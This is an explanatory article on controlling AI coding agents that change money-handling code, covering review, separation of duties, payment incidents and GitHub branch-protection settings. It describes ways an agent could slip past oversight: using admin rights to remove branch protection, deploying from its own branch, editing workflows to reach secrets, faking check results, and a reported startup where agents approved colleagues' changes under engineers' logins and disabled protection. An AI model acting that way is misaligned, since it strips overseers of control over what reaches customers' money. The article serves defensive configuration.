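# Human review and manual deployment for AI agents that change code handling money, and when automatic merging is acceptable

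## From an agent's proposal to running code, and why money code is different

A coding agent is an AI system that edits code, runs commands and submits changes with little or no human help. Some companies already use coding agents on the software behind payments. Stripe's *Minions* reports that by February 2026 the company, which processes payments for other businesses, was merging more than 1,300 changes a week in which agents wrote all of the code. People reviewed those changes.

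Under human review with manual deployment, an agent may propose a change, but people make two decisions. A person reads the whole change and decides whether to merge it into the company's code, and a person then decides when to release the new version to customers. Automatic merging replaces the first decision with rules set in advance, so no person approves that particular change. This is easy to accept for a spelling correction on a help page. For code that calculates how much to pay someone, whether it is acceptable depends on what else would catch a mistake and how much money could be paid out before anyone noticed.

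### One change, from task to customers' accounts

Suppose a company pays people who sell through its website. It charges a fee of 1.5% on each payout and has always rounded the fee up to a whole cent. After sellers complain, the company decides to round to the nearest cent instead, rounding half cents up. An engineer describes the task in a sentence or two and assigns it to a coding agent.

The agent starts a branch, a separate line of the code's history where edits don't affect the main code. It searches the code for the line that computes the fee and replaces the function that rounds up with one that rounds to the nearest whole number. GitHub, the largest code host, describes a similar sequence for its own agent, which researches the code, plans, and then edits on a branch inside a temporary development environment. Each saved set of edits is a commit, and the latest is the head commit.

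Comparing the branch with the main code produces a diff, which shows every line that the change adds, removes or alters, including lines in configuration, generated files and lists of dependencies (the outside software that the code relies on). The diff for the rounding fix could be two lines, one removed and one added. If the agent also brought in a new library to do the arithmetic, the only visible trace of it might be one extra line in the dependency list.

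The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the platform keeps separate from the main code until someone approves and merges it. GitHub introduced pull requests in 2008. According to its *About pull requests*, each one has a page showing the discussion, commits, automated check results and diff. A pull request can start as a draft, which nobody can merge. GitHub doesn't ask the code owners, the people or teams whose approval the company requires for particular files, to review it until it is no longer a draft.

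Tests, a trial build and security scans run automatically on the proposal. A company can make any of these a required check, which must pass before a merge. The required checks and approvals together form the merge gate, the conditions that the platform enforces. Code can meet those conditions and still be faulty. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns reviewers about "code that compiles, passes every test, and is wrong." Suppose the tests here cover a payout of $10.00, where the fee is exactly 15 cents, and one of $10.50, where 15.75 cents should round to 16. Both tests pass, but the agent used the built-in rounding function of Python, a common programming language, which rounds an exact half to the nearest even number. On a payout of $3.00, the fee comes to 4.5 cents. The company had decided to round this up to 5, but the new code charges 4.

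Approval is a person's recorded agreement that the change may merge. It should refer to the head commit, because any commit the agent adds afterwards changes what the person agreed to. A reviewer who knows the seller contract and how Python rounds would probably catch the missing cent, but one who sees only a two-line change and passing checks might well miss it.

Merging adds the approved change to the main code. The merged code is usually what the reviewer read, but not always. On 23 April 2026, a fault in GitHub's merge queue, a feature that lines up approved pull requests and can merge several as a group, caused some merges to undo changes merged earlier. GitHub (2026) counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories (a repository is a project's store of code) and could not safely repair all of them automatically. An affected payments team could have found an old fee formula back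 in its main code, even though its records showed that the new one had been approved.

A merged change takes effect only once it has been built and deployed. The build turns source code into the package that servers run, and deployment starts running that package on the systems that serve customers. Manual deployment starts only when an authorised person decides it should, even if scripts carry out the steps. GitHub's version makes the deployment job wait until a reviewer clicks "Approve and deploy". GitHub explains that the job can't access the passwords and keys for the live system until then. After deployment, the next payout run uses the new rounding, and sellers' balances change.

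Many companies deploy automatically after every merge, so merging a change also deploys it, whether or not the reviewer thinks of it that way.

### The powers to write, approve and deploy

Writing a change, approving it and deploying it are three separate permissions. Separation of duties is the rule that no single person or system can both make a change and approve it, and companies often extend the rule to deployment. Permissions on the platform depend on identity, meaning the account or credential behind an action, so an agent that runs under an engineer's own login has all of that engineer's permissions.

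An identity that can both write and approve has nobody to disagree with it. If the agent took "nearest cent" to mean whatever Python does by default, it is likely to bring the same assumption to a review of its own work. GitHub's rules for its Copilot agent, as they stood in April 2026, kept these powers apart. The agent could push changes to one branch only, and it could neither approve nor merge a pull request. GitHub also barred the person who had requested the work from approving it. Where a repository requires approvals, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells that person to find another reviewer. This can look fussy when the person wrote none of the code. Without the rule, though, one engineer could have an agent write anything at all and wave it through alone. (Some products now let an AI give the approval itself, which reopens the question.)

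Write access combined with deployment access is worse in one respect, since the holder can run code that nobody approved. Even if the merge gate works perfectly, an agent with credentials for the live system could bypass it by deploying straight from its own branch. The main code would then no longer match what customers are using.

When the same person approves and deploys a change, the company loses a second look and a separate judgement about timing. A reviewer who missed the $3.00 case on Tuesday will probably miss it again on Thursday. A colleague seeing the release fresh has other questions, such as whether the month-end payouts run that night and who will be watching the balances. GitHub's tools can now enforce part of this separation. According to GitHub's *Actions* (2023), a reviewer for a protected system could previously start a deployment and then approve it. GitHub added a setting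 to prevent this in October 2023, but an administrator still has to switch it on.

GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* holds the developer who clicks "Merge" accountable for the code, whoever or whatever wrote it. This rule assigns responsibility clearly enough, but it doesn't make the click a control, because a developer can merge without reading the code and so do nothing to prevent a fault.

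### What counts as money code

Money code is code or configuration that can change an amount, a recipient, a balance, a limit, or whether and when a payment happens. For most software, restoring the old version fixes a fault, but for money code it stops further harm without recovering the money already lost.

Some payments cannot be reversed once they settle. FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's instant payment service, completes transfers in seconds, and they are final. Settled Bitcoin transfers are also final. A US company that sends the same bank payment twice through the older ACH batch network can reverse the duplicate, but only within a few days, and the reversal may fail if the recipient has already emptied the account. If the reversal fails or the deadline has passed, the company has to ask the recipient to return the money.

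Wrong amounts are also hard to detect. A web page that fails to load produces errors, and a rising error count sets off an alarm. But a payout with a 4-cent fee instead of a 5-cent one completes normally, and the system logs it as a success. Reconciliation, comparing two independent records of the same money to find differences, would probably miss it too, because the company's ledger and its bank statement would show the same wrong figure.

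The change the company in the example wanted, from rounding up to rounding to the nearest cent, costs it about half a cent per payout on average. At two million payouts a month, that is roughly $10,000 a month. The company chose this expense, but an accidental change of the same size would cost just as much and could go on for years.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Deleting one zero changes a fee rate from 0.015 to 0.15, which raises the fee on a $200 payout from $3 to $30. The diff shows one line removed and one added, just as it would for a corrected typo.

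The missing $27 in that case belongs to the seller, who had no say in how the company reviews its code. When a company takes too much from its customers, it records extra income, so its staff have less reason to look for a fault than they would after a loss. Customers who are each a few cents short may never notice.

Much of the code with these properties sits outside any folder named "payments":

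- Exchange-rate settings. A backup rate in a configuration file can price every conversion while the live feed is down. Settings also record how many decimal places a currency has. The Japanese yen has none in ordinary use, so software that assumes two can be wrong by a factor of a hundred.
- Feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of code on or off without a new deployment. If the flags live in a separate service, someone can change what customers pay with no pull request at all. A reused flag contributed to the loss of more than $400 million at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.
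- Scheduled jobs. A payout job set for 1:30 a.m. local time can run twice on the night the clocks go back. An idempotency key, a unique label on a payment request that stops a repeated request from paying twice, helps only if both runs produce the same label.
- Database changes. Converting a column of balances from exact decimals to a format that stores approximations can introduce tiny errors into every later sum, with no edit to the code that does the adding.
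- Tax tables. A wrong rate or start date affects every sale in a region, and the company may owe the tax authority whatever it failed to collect.

Conversely, the payments folder contains plenty of text and layout that cannot move money. Somebody who understands the system has to draw the boundary around money code based on what each line can do. A wider boundary is safer, but it gives the people who review money code more to read, and they are already under strain.

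### The load on reviewers

In March 2026, GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reported that its AI reviewer did more than one in five code reviews on the platform, after tenfold growth in under a year. GitHub later described this as the share of reviews that "involve an agent". The figure counts reviews done by an AI, not reviews in which a person read an agent's code, and it doesn't show whether a person also looked at those changes.

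For code that agents write, the better source is GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's yearly count of activity. Its main result, reported by Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, is that more than 40% of pull requests in September began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. GitHub counted 110 million of these in September, about six times as many as in March, and this is a minimum because it counts only the agents it can detect. These figures imply that total pull requests grew from about 110 million a month to about 270 million in half a year. Agents' pull requests are also somewhat more likely to change several files: about 87% do, against 79% of the rest.

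GitHub judged that human review capacity had already failed to keep pace by the spring. Most of that growth came afterwards. However, GitHub's totals include many projects that do not handle money, so they are weak evidence about any particular payments team.

Stripe is a closer case. InfoQ (2026) reports that more than $1 trillion in annual payment volume depends on the code its agents work on, though we can't tell from that figure how many of the 1,300 weekly changes could alter a payment. GitHub's review guide describes a ten-minute routine for reviewing an agent's pull request. At that speed, reviewing 1,300 of them would take about 217 hours a week, the work of five or six people. A company with thousands of employees can find that many people, but it can't easily find more engineers who know the fee terms in the contracts and remember why last year's rounding fix went wrong. A change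 that needs that knowledge may also take far longer than ten minutes to review. The guide observes that one developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch, which is much faster than a company can train a dozen payments reviewers.

People in finance have begun to raise the same worry. The World Federation of Exchanges' *Safeguarding Operational Resilience in the Era of AI-assisted Coding* quotes an industry report's claim that the volume and speed of AI-generated code "make traditional manual reviews increasingly ineffective". Yadav (2026) argues in *AI-assisted code creates new kinds of risk for payment infrastructure* that companies can now rewrite payment code faster than they can check its reliability, and that banks and processors need new ways to verify changes. Both are judgements from inside the industry, and neither measures how many errors reviewers miss. It is still plausible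 that volume weakens review, because the merge gate records approvals without measuring attention, so a reviewer with forty pull requests waiting can approve them all in a few minutes.

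## How code changes have lost money

Faulty code changes can get through in other ways besides a reviewer approving them without reading. Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a technician missed one server while deploying new code. Compound, a cryptocurrency lending service, gave away a large sum in tokens in 2021 after a unanimous vote approved an upgrade that contained a wrong comparison. Neither case involved AI. An AI model helped write the change that left Moonwell, another lending service, with $1.78 million of unpaid loans in February 2026, though nobody has shown that it wrote the faulty line. In the US bank outages of November 2026, AI's reported role was finding security flaws, which people then hurried to fix.

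### Knight Capital: one server out of eight

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The best account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that closed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case against it. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a programme for retail orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote code so its customers could take part. The code went into SMARS, Knight's order router, which split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders to send to exchanges.

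The new code was to replace Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. It also reused Power Peg's flag, the setting on an order that told the router which feature to run. The flag would start the new feature on a server with the new code, but it would start Power Peg on a server that still had only the old code.

Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for a parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. The feature could still start, but it would no longer stop sending child orders when the parent order was complete.

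From 27 July, Knight put the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. Staged releases, such as canary releases (deploying to a small share of traffic first), can expose a fault while it is still small, but this one probably couldn't have, because the programme that used the flag didn't start until 1 August.

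That morning, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders long after the parent orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders turned into some 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and an unwanted short position of about $3.15 billion in other stocks, and it lost more than $460 million on these positions.

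Starting at about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the 9:30 opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the router, so the orders continued while people looked for the cause. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

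In one attempted repair, staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made matters worse, because incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. Rollback (returning to the previous version) is a common response to a bad release, but here the previous version contained the fault.

The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the deployment could have averted the loss. Acting on the emails could also have averted it, and a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. An automatic cut-off tied to the firm's financial limits would have stopped the orders before anyone understood them. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that system but did not consider more broadly whether others could send erroneous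 orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the 2012 case (SEC, 2013).

### Compound: a missing equals sign

Compound lends cryptocurrency through programs that run on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. In 2021, holders of Compound's token, COMP, had to approve each change to those programs by vote, and an approved change took effect only after a mandatory wait.

Compound rewarded lenders and borrowers with COMP, split equally between the two sides of each market. Blockworks reports that this split had made the effective interest rate negative for some borrowers. Proposal 62 was meant to let the protocol set separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers. According to Compound's newsletter, it also fixed an older bug that had kept certain markets from having a reward.

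The fault was in the way the new code calculated what each user had earned. Compound kept an index for each market, a running total of the COMP earned per token held there. It also stored the index value up to which it had already credited each user. The reward was:

reward = (market's current index − user's stored index) × user's tokens

Each market's index began at a fixed starting value above zero. Some users had joined before their market had an index, so their stored value was zero. For them, the code should have replaced the zero with the starting value before subtracting, but it did this only if the market's current index was greater than the starting value. In markets that hadn't yet paid rewards, the index still equaled the starting value, so the code left the zero in place. The comparison should have been "greater than or equal to".

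If the starting value is 100 and a user holds 5 tokens in a market that has never paid a reward, the correct reward is (100 − 100) × 5 = 0. The faulty code would have calculated (100 − 0) × 5 and credited the user with 500.

Several community members vetted the proposal, according to Tally's newsletter on blockchain governance, and it passed by 729,781 votes to 0. Compound counts votes by token, not by person, so that total doesn't show how many voters had read the code. A test with one long-standing user in a market that had never paid rewards would have exposed the error.

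The change took effect on 29 September. People noticed unusual payouts within a few hours, and The Block published *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) that evening. Compound Labs, which first developed the protocol, announced that the money users had lent or borrowed was safe; only the pool of reward tokens was exposed.

People who knew about the fault in Proposal 62 couldn't stop it immediately, because a repair had to go through the same process as the proposal itself. Tom's Hardware's *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token* dates the proposal's creation to 21 September, eight days before it took effect. The wait gives users time to examine a change and withdraw their money if they dislike it, but here it also kept the faulty version in place. A participant known as Arr00 quickly proposed switching off rewards until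 someone could write a proper repair, but cancelled the proposal after the voting period because it would have made transactions fail and broken outside products that claimed COMP for their users.

Early estimates put the maximum loss at 280,000 COMP, all that the faulty contract held. That maximum rose on 3 October, while the repair was still going through governance, when somebody used a function open to anyone to move roughly 200,000 more COMP from a reserve into the contract. Tom's Hardware put the value of the tokens given away at about $162 million. Compound's founder asked recipients to return them, so the final loss was probably smaller.

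### Moonwell: a price with one factor missing

Moonwell also lends cryptocurrency under rules that token holders vote on. Its borrowers put up other tokens as collateral. If the collateral becomes worth too little, outsiders can repay part of the loan and take collateral in exchange, which is called liquidation. Bots continuously watch for chances to do this. Moonwell relies on programs called oracles for market prices.

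Moonwell accepts cbETH, a token that represents a claim on ether (ETH) plus accumulated rewards. In February 2026, one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH. To get its dollar price, an oracle has to multiply that ratio by the dollar price of ETH, which gave roughly $2,200. The faulty change omitted the multiplication, so the oracle priced cbETH at $1.12. According to BlockSec's *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026), a configuration file specified the cbETH-to-ETH feed instead of the combined dollar feed. The change was meant to let Moonwell capture some of the value that liquidations produce.

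The change took effect at 18:01 UTC on 15 February, and bots began liquidating loans in the same block of transactions. A borrower might have put up 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, for a $10,000 loan. At the false price, that collateral would be valued at $11.20. Ignoring fees and bonuses, a bot could repay about $11 of the loan and take all ten tokens. The borrower would lose the collateral but keep the borrowed $10,000, ending up about $12,000 worse off. Moonwell would still be owed $9,989, with no collateral behind the debt and a borrower with little reason to repay it.

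Liquidators took 1,096 cbETH in this way. A smaller group of users put up a little collateral and borrowed cbETH at the false price. Rekt's anonymous article *Moonwell* lists unpaid loans in eleven currencies totaling $1,779,044.83, and BlockSec's estimate agrees. Borrowers also lost about $2.68 million, according to MEXC's *Moonwell Introduces Recovery Plan And DAO Consolidation Strategy After Oracle Misconfiguration Incident*, and Cryptonomist (2026) counts 181 affected users.

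Moonwell's risk manager noticed the wrong price within four minutes and cut the borrowing limit for cbETH to almost nothing. This stopped new borrowing, but bots could still liquidate existing loans. To correct the price, Moonwell needed a vote and a waiting period that together took five days. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* quotes Moonwell's post-mortem, which said this process "could not be bypassed".

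#### Who had looked at the change

According to Rekt, a Moonwell contributor submitted the change as pull request 578. GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, examined all four changed files and left four comments but did not catch the wrong feed. The change also passed human review, and 99.1% of the votes cast were in favour. It is unclear whether a professional auditor saw it, as the security researcher Pashov wrote only that "possibly a security auditor" had reviewed the code.

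Tests existed too, but none checked whether the price was plausible. Mikko Ohtamaa of the trading company Trading Strategy argued that an automated test suite should catch such an error whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The evidence supports him, since a rule blocking any deployment that changed the price by more than 10% would have stopped the fall from $2,200 to $1.12. Moonwell had reason to want such a rule, because incorrect prices had already cost it $1.7 million and $3.7 million in two incidents the previous autumn. In the second, an oracle had valued one token at more than 1.6 million ETH.

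#### What the AI model did

The commit message credited Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, as co-author. This shows that the contributor used the model on the change, but it doesn't identify who wrote each line. Rekt attributes several specific edits to Claude, including an improved number check, a way to avoid deploying the same oracle twice and a test that every price is above zero. The article also blames the AI for the wrong feed, but the feed isn't on its list of Claude's edits. The contributor may have chosen the feed, copied it from earlier code or accepted it from the model.

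Claude's test that prices are above zero is a sensible precaution, but the incorrect price of $1.12 passes it. A reviewer who saw new tests on oracle prices might reasonably have felt reassured, although none of those tests would have detected a price about 2,000 times too low.

Ohtamaa later gave Claude the same pull request and asked which oracle address was incorrect and why. Because his prompt told Claude that there was an error and roughly where it was, the exercise is poor evidence of what an ordinary AI review would have found. The pace of work may also have contributed. Protos mentions observers who noticed more than 1,000 commits from the previous week on the contributor's profile. Nobody could review that many closely, though the count doesn't show how much time people spent on this one.

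### The bank outages of November 2026

On Monday 16 November 2026, customers of Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and Truist reported trouble reaching their accounts. *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) lists failures within the same few days at Microsoft, Apple, United Airlines, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency.

*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that none of the affected organisations called its outage an attack and most blamed system upgrades that had gone wrong. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a congressional committee on 18 November that there was no indication of a link between the outages. No public account identifies the change that failed at any of the banks, how large it was, or who approved it. Nor does any describe wrong balances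 or payments to the wrong people.

The explanation involving AI is that new models find security flaws very quickly, so banks are hurrying to install fixes, known as patches, before attackers exploit the same flaws. Much of the early coverage relied on one article in *The Washington Sun*. Its three unnamed sources said that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that hurried patches overwhelmed their systems. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) presented this as an admission but relied on the same article. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) has a separate source, a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, who linked botched patches to the banking outages.

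Better support came on 24 November, when Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, attributed the recent glitches to real-time AI cybersecurity patching (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan leads one of the affected banks and presumably has access to its incident records, but a bank looks better if its outage came from tightening security than from careless maintenance. The phrase is also ambiguous, since it could mean that AI found the flaws, wrote the patches or installed them. Most of the other accounts support only the first meaning.

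Hurried patching is at least a plausible cause. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Forlini reports that Bank of America had 3,000 employees working on flaws that AI had exposed and had hired 1,000 contractors to help. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security said that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without the full cycle of tests. Amit Shah, who runs the software company InstaLILY AI, said the person who approves such a patch sees "a recommendation, not the systems it touches." A reviewer who approves a two-line diff without knowing the contract behind it has the same problem.

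Slower patching has its own risks. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit group, compared the outages to closing a bridge to mend a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. This is a fair argument for patching quickly where attackers are active, but it is less persuasive for every patch. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4%. The true share is higher, since some attacks go unnoticed, and AI may shorten the time attackers need. Even so, many patches could probably have waited for a full test. The banking regulator has asked lenders about the outages, and its inquiries may eventually show which patches, if any, caused them.

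### Small diffs, missed steps and long waits

Counting the changed lines would not have helped predict the three losses whose causes are known. Knight's fault was a missing copy, which doesn't appear in any diff. Compound's code lacked one character, and Moonwell's configuration named the wrong feed. The size of each loss depended far more on how fast the software could move money and whether anything limited the total. Compound's loss, for instance, was at first limited only by the number of tokens in the contract. Because all of these changes failed, they can't show whether large changes fail more often than small ones.

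Manual steps can cause harm as well as prevent it. Requiring a person to start a deployment gives them a chance to refuse, but someone copying files to eight servers by hand can miss one. Having a person decide whether to deploy and a script copy the files avoids that error, provided that a check then confirms every server is running the same version.

A compulsory wait before a change takes effect has a similar drawback. It helps only if someone uses the time to look for faults, and at Compound and Moonwell the same wait then delayed the repair. Removing the wait would be dangerous, though. In the same week as Moonwell's loss, an attacker obtained a single key that controlled a service for moving tokens between blockchains, and took about $4.4 million. BlockSec noted that the service had no waiting period and didn't require a second signature.

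A better arrangement is to keep the waiting period for changes but let a few people stop payments immediately. They should be able to halt payments but not redirect them. Their power also has to cover the right operation. Moonwell's risk manager could stop new borrowing within minutes but had no way to stop the liquidations.

AI had a known or reported part only in the last two cases in this table.

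| Case | Size of diff | Reviewers | Deployment | Time to detection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Not published; the fault was a missing copy on one server | Nobody checked the deployment; the SEC's order describes no code review | By hand, in stages over several days | Staff saw the positions at the market's opening; the orders went on for 45 minutes | More than $460 million |
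| Compound, 2021 | An upgrade to the reward rules; the fault was one missing character | Several community members; token holders voted 729,781 to 0 | Took effect after a vote and a compulsory wait | A few hours | About $162 million in tokens, before returns |
| Moonwell, 2026 | Four files; the fault was one wrong price feed | Copilot, human review and a 99.1% vote; no confirmed audit | Took effect after a vote and a compulsory wait | Four minutes | $1.78 million in unpaid loans, plus about $2.68 million for borrowers |
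| US banks, November 2026 | Not published | Not published | Reportedly hurried security patches | Not published | No published figure |

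## Setting permissions so that an agent can propose but not merge

The company with the rounding fix wants its agent to write code and open pull requests, and people to merge them. On GitHub this takes a series of settings, and several of the defaults are too loose for code that handles money. The agent's account comes first, because the later rules work only if GitHub can tell the agent from a person. GitLab, a rival platform, has most of the same controls but calls pull requests "merge requests".

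### An account with no power over the gate

The agent needs its own account and should never use an engineer's login. GitHub records which account approved a change, but not whether a person or an agent was using it. An agent with an engineer's login can approve a colleague's pull request, and the record will show an ordinary approval by that engineer. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a fintech startup, Bashi AI, where agents routinely did this and also turned off branch protection to make particular merges.

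On GitHub, an agent usually gets its access through a GitHub App, which is an identity for software, and an administrator grants the app permissions by category. A coding agent needs permission to write code and open pull requests, but not the permissions for administration, deployments or workflows (the scripts that run builds and tests). If the app lacks the workflows permission, GitHub rejects any push from it that changes those scripts. In GitLab, a project access token creates a bot user with a role, and the Developer role is enough to push a branch and open a merge request.

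GitHub's Copilot agent comes with a separate identity. It signs its commits, and GitHub lists the developer who requested the work as co-author and links each commit to a log of the agent's session. The signature is useful because Git, the version-control software, lets anyone type any name into a commit's author field. With another vendor's agent, the company may have to set all this up itself.

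An agent with administrator rights could remove the merge gate, merge its change and put the gate back. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that branch protection doesn't apply to administrators by default, so the agent could merge without removing the gate unless someone had changed that setting.

Rulesets, GitHub's newer form of branch protection, also have a list of accounts that may bypass the rules. Since May 2026, administrators have been able to add individual accounts to this list, including service accounts (GitHub, 2026). An ordinary bypass requires a deliberate action and leaves prominent entries in the audit log. But GitHub also offers an "exempt" status, intended for trusted, high-volume automation, that "silently skips enforcement" (*New ruleset bypass type*, 2025). Someone setting up a coding agent could easily think the agent qualifies. The safest check is to read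 the bypass list, since an exempt account may leave little in the log.

An agent with deployment credentials could run its code on the live system without a merge. GitHub keeps the secrets that Copilot can read separate from those of GitHub Actions, the service that runs workflows, so deployment keys can stay in Actions. An agent might still reach those keys indirectly by editing a workflow, since workflows can read Actions secrets. So by default, no workflow runs on Copilot's changes until a person with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". That person should first check the workflows folder for edits.

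GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that administrators can now remove the approval step for these workflows to get test results sooner. In a payments repository, approval is worth the delay unless the workflows that run on pull requests have no access to anything valuable.

### Protecting the branches

Protection should cover the main branch and every other branch the company deploys from. If the company creates a branch for each release, a name pattern can cover them all. GitHub's *About rulesets* gives the example `releases/**/*`, which matches every branch whose name starts with "releases/". The company should also restrict who can create release branches. Otherwise an agent could create one, and a deployment script might deploy it.

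Every change to these branches should require a pull request. GitHub blocks force pushes to them by default. A force push replaces a branch's history and can leave the branch pointing at commits that nobody approved.

The option "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" applies the rules to administrators too. An administrator who needs to act fast in an emergency can still edit the rule, but only as a separate, deliberate step. That slows the response slightly, but a short delay can also prevent mistakes. Knight's staff spread their fault to seven more servers with a hurried repair.

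These rules still don't stop the agent from merging, whatever its instructions say, because any account with write access can normally merge a pull request that meets the conditions. To let only people merge, the company can turn on "Restrict who can push to matching branches" and name a team that contains only people. The team's members still need a pull request and passing checks. The equivalent in a ruleset is "restrict updates", which lets only accounts with bypass permission update the branch, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*. Those accounts also bypass the other rules in the same ruleset, so "restrict updates" belongs in a ruleset of its own. A second ruleset, with nobody on its bypass list, can hold the approval and test rules, and GitHub will apply both rulesets. GitLab is simpler here, because each protected branch has a setting for which roles may merge.

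GitHub's auto-merge feature is best left off for the repository. According to GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request*, anyone with write access can enable it on a pull request. People may still have to approve the change, unlike with automatic merging, but the pull request merges as soon as the last required approval or check arrives, so a reviewer's approval can trigger the merge.

### Whose approval counts

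A rule that requires one approval and nothing else accepts it from any account with write access. On GitHub, an app with permission to open pull requests can also review them, so a second agent might supply the approval. Copilot's reviewer can too if a company turns that on, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Requiring approval from a code owner and naming only people as owners prevents this. Agents can still comment and approve, but their approvals won't satisfy the rule.

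The CODEOWNERS file matches file paths to people or teams. GitHub's *About code owners* describes several ways it can go wrong. If two lines match the same file, GitHub uses the later one. GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax. If a line names a team that doesn't exist or lacks write access, GitHub assigns no owner, so one misspelled team name can leave the payouts folder unprotected. GitHub highlights such errors when someone opens the file on its website, but a team that never does so could miss them.

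One approval is enough even when a line in GitHub's owners file lists several owners. A company that wants two approvals for its payout code can use GitHub's required reviewer rule, which sets how many approvals a named team must give for changes to particular paths (*Required reviewer rule is now generally available*, 2026). GitLab uses the same kind of owners file, as tenthirtyam (2026) notes, and its file can itself require more than one approval.

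#### The person who asked for the change

GitHub doesn't let an account approve its own pull request. Giving the agent its own account weakens this protection, because the engineer who assigned the task is no longer the author and could approve the result alone.

GitHub has closed this gap for Copilot. The engineer who asks Copilot for a pull request can still click "approve", but GitHub doesn't count that approval toward the required number. Needing someone else's approval also helps catch mistakes in the task itself. If the request for the rounding fix didn't mention exact halves, the engineer who wrote it probably wasn't thinking about them and may not look for them in the diff.

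The rule covers GitHub's own agent. For another vendor's agent, the company would need a similar safeguard, such as a required check that compares the person who assigned the task with the people who approved the result.

#### Commits that arrive after approval

If a code owner approves the rounding fix and the agent then pushes another commit to tidy up a nearby function, the new code can merge unread if the approval still stands. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker could use the same opening to slip in dangerous code just before a merge. GitHub's option to dismiss stale approvals prevents both by cancelling an approval when the diff no longer matches the one approved. Bringing the branch up to date with main can also change the diff, so reviewers will sometimes have to approve again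 when the agent has written nothing new.

Permissions should also control who can dismiss a reviewer's objection. When a reviewer has requested changes and isn't available, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection, possibly including the agent. In 2026, GitHub added a way to limit this to named people (*Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets*).

Cancelling old approvals doesn't help when the reviewer writes the last commit. A code owner reading the rounding fix might notice the $3.00 case, push a correction to the agent's branch and then approve the whole pull request, though nobody else has read the correction. Requiring someone other than the last pusher to approve the latest push means a second person has to review it. GitHub presents this as a compromise for teams that find it too disruptive to cancel every stale approval, and recommends cancelling them if unapproved additions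 are a concern. Code that handles money should have both settings. GitLab's nearest setting is stricter and can prevent everyone who added a commit from approving.

If Ana asks Copilot for a change and Ben corrects the code himself, neither of them can give the final approval, so the company needs a third code owner. If the company has only two, Ben should leave his correction as a comment for Copilot to act on.

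### Testing the commit that will merge

Each required check should be named individually and should pass on the head commit. Any merge script the company has written should also read the named checks on that commit, because a summary of several results can hide a failure. GitLab's basic setting requires the whole pipeline (GitLab's term for a set of automated jobs) to succeed.

GitHub counts a required check as passed if its result is "successful", "skipped" or "neutral". A change can therefore pass the check even if a condition in the workflow skips the payout tests. One defence is to make the required check a final job that always runs, and fails unless every earlier test job succeeded.

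Any account with write access can also report a result for any check. An agent could, in principle, mark the payout tests as passed without running them. To prevent this, an administrator can set the check to accept results only from the app that normally runs it. Job names should also be unique, because two jobs with the same name make it unclear which result GitHub is using.

Two changes that pass their tests separately can still fail when combined. For example, one pull request might change the payout function to accept cents instead of dollars, while another adds a bonus payment that calls the function with an amount in dollars. Each works with the existing main code, but once both merge, a $200 bonus pays out $2. A merge queue tests each pull request together with the latest main code and any pull requests ahead of it, so a test of the bonus would fail before the second merge.

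A merge queue needs the test workflow to run on merge group events as well as on pull requests. Otherwise, as GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* explains, the queue waits for results that the workflow never sends. A branch protection rule with a wildcard in its branch pattern can't use a queue, so a team can't require one on all release branches with a single wildcard rule. Private repositories also need GitHub Enterprise Cloud to use a queue, according to GitHub's *Merging a pull request with a merge queue*.

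A small team without that plan can require branches to be up to date before merging. This catches the same faults, but every remaining pull request has to be updated and retested after each merge, which is tolerable with a few merges a day.

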